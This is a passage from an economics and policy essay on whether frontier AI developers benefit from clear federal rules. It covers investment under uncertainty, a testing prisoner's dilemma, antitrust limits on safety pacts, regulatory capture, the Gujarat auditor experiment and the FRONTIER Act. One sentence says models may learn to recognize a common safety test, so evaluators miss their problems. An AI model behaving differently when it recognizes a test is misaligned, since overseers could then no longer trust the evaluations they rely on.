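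If the developer is certain to get permission, the project is worth $11 billion more than if it builds at once. Knowing the answer early adds $5 billion and the answer always being yes adds $7 billion, while permission costs $1 billion. The larger gain comes from the rule being lenient, so an executive who asks for clarity may mainly want permission. A clear rule can also be strict. If the government clearly banned the model, the project would be worth nothing, and the developer would have been better off with a vague policy and an even chance of permission.

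A regulator can't honestly promise to approve a model that nobody has tested. A clear rule can specify the tests a model must pass, but the model may still fail them. The consequences of failure could matter more. If half of all models failed but the developer could repair a failed one for $3 billion, the project would be worth $12.5 billion before other compliance costs. The rule also has to stay in place until the model is on sale, and an administration can't promise that its successors will keep it.

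### Evidence that uncertainty reduces investment

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index by counting newspaper articles that discussed the economy, uncertainty and policy together. To check it, they had people read 12,000 articles. A rise in the index as large as the one from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012 was followed by a fall of about 6% in American investment.

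A recession can raise uncertainty and reduce investment at the same time, so the three economists also compared companies. Uncertainty about government spending should matter more to a company that sells a lot to the government. According to their article *Higher policy uncertainty curbs business investment and employment growth*, the comparison controlled for lasting differences between companies and for events that affected all of them at once. When uncertainty rose, the companies that depended more on government purchases reduced investment and employment.

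Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, also used a news-based index. They estimated that when uncertainty doubled, companies' quarterly investment rates fell by about 8.7% on average, according to Purdue University (2017), or about $87 million for a company that normally invested $1 billion a quarter. The effect was significantly stronger for companies whose investments were hard to reverse, as Dixit and Pindyck's theory predicts. Jirasavetakul and Spilimbergo (2018), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty in Turkey*, found a similar pattern when they compared industries whose investments were harder or easier to reverse.

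This is good evidence that uncertain policy holds back investment in general. But the American index covers everything from wars to the debt ceiling, and it may also rise when companies expect policy to get worse, not just less predictable. None of these economists isolated uncertainty about whether a company will be allowed to sell its product, so we can't tell from their figures how much a frontier AI law would be worth to OpenAI.

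Anthropic's share price is much weaker evidence. The shares soared on November 30, the day Amodei shared his essay calling for a federal law (Nitzberg, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, 2026). They closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). But they had already gained almost 11% on the previous trading day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026).

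Investors had other reasons to buy. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) mentions an expected cybersecurity announcement and growing optimism among analysts. The shares were also recovering from a low of $73.85, below that month's IPO price of $83. Amodei's essay also announced a delay to Anthropic's next model, which was bad news for investors. One day's price movement isn't enough to separate the effects of these factors.

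### One rule in place of many

A national rule could also spare a developer from complying with many states' rules at once. In March 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed the White House's plan for a single framework as a way to prevent a "50-state patchwork" (*U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI*, 2026).

The saving depends on how the state laws differ. When one law is stricter, a developer can usually follow it everywhere. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline. Its lawyers still have to check two definitions of an incident and file two reports, but that is a small cost for a company spending billions on a model. The cost becomes serious when laws conflict, for example if one state required developers to publish a test that another required them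 to keep secret.

A single rule would be worth more to a developer if states could block releases, but they can't under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Suppose three states each had a 10% chance of blocking a model, and the developer could not withdraw it from one state alone. If the states decided independently, the chance of release would be about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With one regulator applying the same standard, it would be 90%. States looking at the same evidence would often agree, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

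A mistake by a single regulator can also do more damage. The June order took Fable 5 offline for everyone. A federal law would not replace the EU's AI Act, so an American developer with European customers would still have at least two sets of duties. If Congress wrote the law as a minimum standard, as Amodei now says he would mostly prefer, states could add to it and the saving would be even smaller.

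### A common floor for competitors

Developers compete on speed, and safety work takes time. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

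Economists would call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse than if they had cooperated. Suppose two developers, A and B, would each earn $10 billion before paying for careful testing, which costs $2 billion. If only one of them tests, the other launches first and takes $3 billion of the tester's profit. Skipping the tests also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would anger the public and reduce both companies' sales. Each developer that skips the tests therefore costs each company an expected $2 billion.

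| Profits in billions of dollars | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 11 |
| **A skips the tests** | A earns 11, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B tests, A earns $11 billion by skipping testing and $8 billion by testing. If B skips, A earns $6 billion by skipping and $3 billion by testing. A therefore skips in either case, and so does B, so each earns $6 billion instead of the $8 billion it would earn if both tested. A law that made both companies test would raise both their profits, so each would accept the cost of testing as long as its rival had to bear it too.

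In this example, a developer gains $3 billion by skipping the tests, so the expected penalty must be higher than that to deter it. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make no difference. Giving the regulator the power to hold back an untested model would work better than most fines, because it would take away the developer's head start.

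The law also has to cover every serious competitor, which an American law could not do with Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

The argument for a common floor also requires that developers expect to suffer from an accident themselves. If all the harm fell on other people, each company would earn $10 billion by skipping the tests and only $8 billion by running them, so both would oppose the law even if the public badly needed it. The argument can therefore explain why companies support precautions against a disaster that would turn people against the whole industry, but not why they would support precautions against harms the industry could ignore.

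Companies that compete for years might keep up safety standards without a law, because each would expect its rivals to cut corners next time if it did so now. But this works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, and most safety testing happens in private.

### The antitrust problem with a private pact

The two developers could instead sign an agreement to test, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, such as price fixing, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks a coordinated pause in development could be the most useful safety measure available. But a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which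 is one of the main things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

Good intentions may not be a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The justices would not consider whether competition was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided in favor of it.

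A public rule avoids most of this difficulty. Companies can obey a statute without agreeing on anything with their rivals, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally allowed companies to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 shows how much this difference matters. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal deal to slow down, mostly on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay on pacing AI. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to the companies asking Congress or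 the White House for regulation. Huamani adds that they accept a company's right to slow down on its own.

The plaintiffs may have trouble showing that friendly public replies to an essay amounted to an agreement. But even a weak antitrust case is expensive to defend, and a successful plaintiff can normally recover three times its damages. A cautious company lawyer might well advise against further talks.

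Amodei had expected this problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Earlier in the year, senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The Trump administration was unsympathetic. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is much more than permission to talk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing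 of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed an exemption but wanted government guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department comments on a particular plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance, because developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

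Companies have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on the subject at the end of its term, and that officials asked for ideas on new guidance in February 2026. ICLE, a law and economics research center, points out that the harm from this uncertainty is hard to see because it consists of collaborations that never happen. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from a rival.

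Felstead wants Congress to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law gives joint research some protection, including a limit on damages, but excludes agreements to restrict output. An amendment could allow short, reviewable pauses after developers discover a specific danger. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

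Miller is probably right about exchanging test methods or warning a rival of a flaw. The antitrust argument for a public rule is much stronger when companies want to limit the pace of training or the timing of releases, because those limits directly reduce what customers can buy.

### Customers, insurers and courts

A hospital that buys an AI model can't easily judge how safe the model is. Suppose it would pay $100,000 a year for a safe model but only $40,000 for one that staff had to watch constantly. If half the models on sale are safe and the hospital can't tell which, it might offer $70,000 for any of them. A careful developer would then get no more for its model than a careless one would. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the used-car market as his example. A regulator's test could solve it by letting the hospital identify the safe models and pay full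 price for them.

The test helps only if careless developers fail it. If every model passes, the hospital learns nothing from a pass, and an accident involving one approved model may make buyers distrust the other approved models. A famous developer may also gain less than an unknown one, because customers already trust it.

Business customers also want to know that a model will still be available next month. Legion LegalTech lost access to Fable 5 in June through no fault of its own. A law that limited when officials could suspend a model, and for how long, would make it safer for companies like Legion to build products on AI models.

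Insurers need to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. *The Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. A law could help by requiring developers to report incidents, which would give insurers data. It could also set standards that insurers could use when setting premiums, much as the nuclear plants' insurer uses peer-review grades.

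This would work best for ordinary losses, such as a faulty program that shuts a shop's website for a day. Insurers can cover many such losses because they seldom all happen at once. But a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers at the same time, and good standards would not make that risk easy to spread. In the 1950s, private insurers could not cover the full risk of nuclear accidents, so Congress limited the industry's liability and promised public money.

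A clear rule can help or hurt a developer in court. If someone sues over harm that an AI model caused, the judge or jury may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer that followed a detailed safety law can use its compliance as evidence that it did. In most states, compliance does not settle the matter, because a jury may find that a careful company would have done more. But breaking the law can be enough to prove negligence, so the rule would be most valuable to a developer that was confident of obeying it.

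Congress can give companies much stronger protection by overriding state injury law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter blocked most of an injured patient's claims against its maker. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm keep her award against a drug company, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. The medical device statute expressly displaced state requirements, while the drug statute had no such clause for prescription medicines.

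An AI developer would therefore have good reason to watch the wording closely. A clear standard of care can help both sides by making lawsuits more predictable. Immunity, by contrast, saves the developer money mainly by leaving victims to bear their own losses. Amodei's November essay rejected this kind of immunity.

These effects on trust are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of them for frontier AI because the state laws are so new.

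### Why a developer might prefer vague rules

Precise rules can become obsolete. One expert in the Chamber's survey preferred guidance to a statute for this reason, because officials can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. A developer might spend heavily to meet a standard for one kind of model just before the industry moves to another. Frequent updates would keep the standard current but remove much of the certainty that made it valuable.

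A precise rule is also easier to evade. A developer can stop training just below a law's computing threshold and improve the model in ways the law doesn't count. The rule then doesn't protect a careful company against a less careful rival that stays within the law. Under a vaguer duty to take reasonable care, the rival would at least risk a court finding its conduct unreasonable.

A single bad standard may be worse for safety than several different ones. If every developer must pass the same test, and models learn to recognize it, all the developers will miss the same problems, which companies or states using different tests might have found. Developers that have invested money in passing the old test may also resist a better one.

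Finally, a developer that officials favor may do better without a rule. If it had a 95% chance of permission for the $10 billion model, building at once would be worth 0.95 × 24 − 10, or $12.8 billion. A clear rule that guaranteed permission at a cost of $2 billion would be worth only $12 billion, so the company would oppose it. A company that officials disliked might have a 20% chance of permission and could expect to lose $5.2 billion by building at once. The same rule would make the project worthwhile for that company.

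This fits some of what happened in 2026. Musk and Zuckerberg got Trump to postpone an executive order in May, while Anthropic, which the government had punished twice, asked for a detailed federal law. But Anthropic had already supported binding rules in California in 2025, before either punishment, so the punishments can't fully explain its position. Political favor can also disappear at the next election or after one quarrel with the president. A developer planning to spend billions on data centers that will run for years might reasonably accept the burden of a rule it doesn't need today.

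## How regulation can favour large firms and be captured by them

A large developer can also gain from a rule that hurts its competitors more than it hurts the developer. Opponents of AI licensing often raise this danger, and economists have studied it in other industries for more than fifty years. But most of the AI policy experts researchers interviewed in 2024 were more afraid that companies would get weak rules, or none.

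### Why companies might want regulation

The economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. He starts from the government's power to coerce. An industry could ask for cash, but new companies would enter the market to share it. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political influence to ask for control over who may enter. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such policies because each voter loses too little to study the matter, while the companies gain a great deal.

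Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two results fit his theory, but a government that wanted to protect its roads would also produce the third.

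Some of his own data show that regulation doesn't always favor the biggest companies, since small companies can have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest got 3.8%.

In their chapter on Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, and a retrospective in ProMarket says he claimed too much with the words "as a rule". Sam Peltzman, the critic of the FDA, later offered a milder version of Stigler's claim. He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety and still burden small companies more than large ones, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). His examples are the FDA's requirement that drugs be proven to work and the bank reforms of 2010,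 after which many small banks closed.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs rivals more, they have to charge more or sell less, and the company can take their customers or raise its own prices. A rule can start hurting rivals at once, whereas a company that tries to ruin them by selling below cost has to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

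In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described an alliance that helps such rules pass. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. R Street applies both ideas to AI and warns that sincere campaigners can shape how lawmakers see a new technology, which gives industry lobbyists a chance to change the details in their favour. Yandle's theory helps explain why a law passes, but not whether the law is good. Sunday closing may have reduced drunkenness even though bootleggers profited from it.

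### A rule that costs $30 million a year

Suppose a safety law costs each developer it covers $30 million a year, regardless of size, for compliance staff, audits and secure computers. The table compares a law that covers every developer with one that covers only those with at least $500 million in revenue. All the figures are invented.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
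|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |
| $500 million | 6% of revenue | 6% of revenue |
| $100 million | 30% of revenue | Nothing |

Without a threshold, the smallest developer might well close, but that alone would not make the law profitable for the largest. If each extra dollar of sales brings 20 cents of profit, the largest developer needs $150 million in new sales to recover its $30 million. Winning all of the smallest developer's customers would add only $100 million in sales. If both smaller developers closed and the largest won all their customers, it would gain $120 million in profit and come out $90 million ahead. A law like this therefore helps the largest developer against rivals only if it removes a fairly large one, or a small one that would have grown.

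The threshold protects the smallest developer but creates a problem for one about to cross it. A developer with $490 million in revenue that wins a $20 million contract earns $4 million more in profit and then has to pay $30 million to comply. Its profit would not exceed that of a developer just below the threshold until its revenue passed $650 million. It might therefore turn customers away or sell itself to a larger company.

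Lawmakers can avoid this by phasing in the duties. If the cost rose steadily from nothing at $500 million in revenue to $30 million at $800 million, each extra dollar of revenue would add 10 cents in compliance costs and still leave the developer 10 cents of profit. Cheap duties, such as reporting a stolen model, could apply to all developers from the start.

Measuring the burden against revenue can also exaggerate it in frontier AI, because developers may spend far more than they earn. For a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $1 billion in yearly spending, the same $30 million is 30% of revenue but only 3% of spending. Its model may be as dangerous as any other developer's, which is a good reason to consider spending as well as revenue when deciding which firms to regulate, as Anthropic's framework does.

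### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, fought the FDA's authority over tobacco all the way to the Supreme Court. In February 2000, it decided to support FDA regulation. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) describes how the company then helped to write the bills. When one draft left smokers free to win damages under state law, its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything it could to kill the bill. It also criticized two early bills in public while rallying support for them in private, so that it would not seem to be dictating terms.

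Barker studied a bill that failed in 2008, but the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 kept its main compromises. The FDA could regulate what went into cigarettes, but only Congress could ban cigarettes or remove their nicotine entirely. The ban on flavorings exempted menthol, and the FDA could not raise the buying age above 18. Barker quotes congressional analysts who said the earlier bill tried to balance the interests of Philip Morris and the leading anti-tobacco groups. The alliance between the company and these groups was much like the one Yandle described.

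The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* reports that Philip Morris had 50.4% of the American market in late 2008 and that most smaller cigarette makers opposed the legislation. A spokeswoman for Reynolds, the second-largest company, gave CSP Daily News part of the reason: limits on marketing make it harder to persuade smokers to switch brands, which is the only way a company can grow in a shrinking market. Reynolds and Lorillard later sued over the marketing limits, but Philip Morris did not join them.

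The law also let brands already on sale in early 2007 stay on the market while newer products needed the FDA's permission, which favored established companies. The fees did not favor them, because each company pays according to its market share, and Philip Morris pays the most.

This case fits the theory well, though the effect on competition is hard to measure. Philip Morris sold about half of American cigarettes before the law and about the same share ten years later. The company's motive also doesn't settle whether the public gained. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, called the earlier bill strong and good for public health. Andrew von Eschenbach, who ran the agency at the time, feared that the bill would make people think cigarettes were safe. Barker wanted Congress to wait until it could pass a law without heavy industry influence, but waiting would have left cigarettes outside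 the FDA's control.

### Market concentration after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which European regulators began to enforce on May 25, 2018, limits how companies collect and share personal data. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. Researchers could observe one of its effects on competition directly, because when a website uses another company's technology, for example to show advertisements or count visitors, the visitor's browser contacts that company.

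Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which technology vendors each site used. One week after enforcement of the EU's GDPR began, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration, the degree to which a few vendors dominate, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase.

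Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration rose 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. Regulators had criticized advertising vendors most. But they did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they no longer expected penalties. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and the study had no good comparison group, so its one-week figures are more reliable than its later ones.

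*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect to six months after. Websites reduced their use of outside web technology vendors, and less popular websites made the largest cuts. All the vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and visitor analytics.

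Small vendors probably lost business here because their customers were afraid, whereas small developers in the fixed-cost example lose because they can't afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because they seemed legally safer. The same could happen in AI even if the law exempted every start-up. A hospital that might be liable for a model's mistakes would have a reason to buy from OpenAI instead of a little-known company. A regulator could reduce this effect by testing small developers' models at public expense.

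### How companies can capture AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence. By this definition, a company that helps officials write a better rule has not captured them. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and other nonprofits, mostly in the United States. None of the experts they contacted worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

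Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of these said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, and another said that developers were not yet pursuing such barriers. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured. The sample was small and not random, and there were almost no AI rules to enforce at the time, so the study is better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

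The experts' most common concern was that companies shape what officials know and discuss. In 15 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, such as promoting a company's own voluntary safety policy as the model for a law. In nine, they mentioned companies controlling information, for instance by publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that officials who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. The best remedy is a regulator that employs people who can test models themselves and has a legal right to see company records. Access helped METR, an outside organisation, discover a monitoring flaw at Anthropic. Without access, a regulator can miss changes to a product, as the FAA did with Boeing's MCAS software.

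Officials can also turn to university researchers, who may depend on the industry too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for or received funding from large technology companies. Public grants and publicly funded computing power would give researchers an alternative to industry support.

Staff who move between government and industry are another concern, because officials may go easy on a company that might hire them. In 2024, Wei and colleagues' experts disagreed about how much this mattered, but several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that government lawyers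 who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had generally been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps to show their skill. A waiting period like the one for senior bank examiners keeps companies from rewarding leniency with an immediate job, but it may also discourage AI engineers from joining the government, so the regulator would probably have to pay them more.

Fees are most dangerous when a company can withhold them or when they depend on what the regulator decides. A compulsory fee set by law, like the FDA's, avoids both problems, though the industry can still bargain over what the agency will do with the money.

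Lobbying came up in 13 of the 17 interviews. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 cases that fit known patterns of capture in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Arguments that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The study covers tactics that journalists reported and does not measure whether they changed any law. A company may also sincerely believe that a rule would stifle innovation. Most of the experts interviewed doubted that transparency measures, such as disclosing lobbyists' meetings, would be enough.

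Groups other than AI companies might also lobby a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors and other professionals whose work AI threatens could press it to protect their jobs. A law that limited the regulator to catastrophic risks would give it good grounds to refuse them.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

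The remedy with the best evidence addresses the tendency of auditors to go easy on the companies that hire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's courts had required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and measured air and water pollution. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, which suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

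The researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured again at a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
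- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to factories that had kept it. Auditors there reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

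Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better people. The factories then cut their emissions, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

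The researchers tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The regulator's powers also mattered, because they meant an honest report could have consequences. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of these factories. In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state.

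AI developers would be harder to audit this way. A second engineer can check a smokestack reading by measuring again a week later, but two evaluators may disagree about what a frontier model's test results mean. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while few organizations can evaluate a frontier model. An evaluator new to a company might also need months to learn its systems. A regulator could still pay evaluators from a common fund, assign them for two or three years at a time, and have its own staff repeat a random sample of their tests.

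### What a company's support says about a rule

Large companies' support for a rule is usually weak evidence that the rule is bad, though critics often treat it as proof. Suppose Congress considers 100 safety rules, half of which would serve the public, and large companies support 20 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. Then 40% of the rules they support are good, compared with 50% of all the rules. Anyone who rejected every rule with industry support would reject 20 good ones. If companies supported good rules as often as bad ones, perhaps because they wanted their rivals to take the same precautions, their support would not be evidence either way.

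A company's opposition to a rule is also a poor guide to whether the rule will hurt it. American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken the EU's data protection law, but Google gained market share from it. Accusations of capture can be self-serving too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations made by companies and investors who would gain from having no regulation.

The details a company fights for are better evidence of its aims than its general support for regulation. Philip Morris said it favored regulation but threatened to kill a bill over lawsuits. Similarly, Anthropic has called for strict rules, but its draft bill requires a court order. The company has promised to revise the draft.

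### Whether the FRONTIER Act is a barrier to entry

A barrier to entry keeps out careful newcomers as well as careless ones. A safety rule may also cost newcomers money, but it should require precautions that reduce the danger, and require the same ones of established companies. The table applies five questions based on this distinction to the FRONTIER Act.

| Question | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Do the duties follow the danger? | Partly. They depend on computing power and company size, so a rich laboratory with no revenue escapes the heavier ones. |
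| Can a careful newcomer afford them? | Usually. Only the very largest companies need a licensed verifier. |
| Do established companies have to change? | Somewhat. They already write safety plans, but the largest would have to let an outsider judge whether the plans are good enough. |
| Do existing products escape? | Not from registration, which a large developer needs even to keep operating a frontier model. |
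| Can officials or rivals keep a newcomer out? | Hardly. The government has to accept a properly completed registration, and rivals have no say. |

The bill would burden most heavily the companies just above its threshold for "large" developers, which is $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. If the duties cost such a company $30 million a year, that would be 60% of its revenue but only about 9% of its average yearly AI spending. The real cost would probably be lower, since the yearly audit checks only whether the company has followed its own plan.

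The bill is therefore a weak barrier to entry. The greater risk is that companies could satisfy it easily, as most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared. A large developer would choose and pay its own auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. Congress could instead have the Commerce Department assign the auditors, repeat some of their checks, and pay them from a fund to which developers contribute in proportion to their size. Companies below the bill's "large" threshold would pay nothing, so protecting start-ups would be a poor reason to oppose this change.
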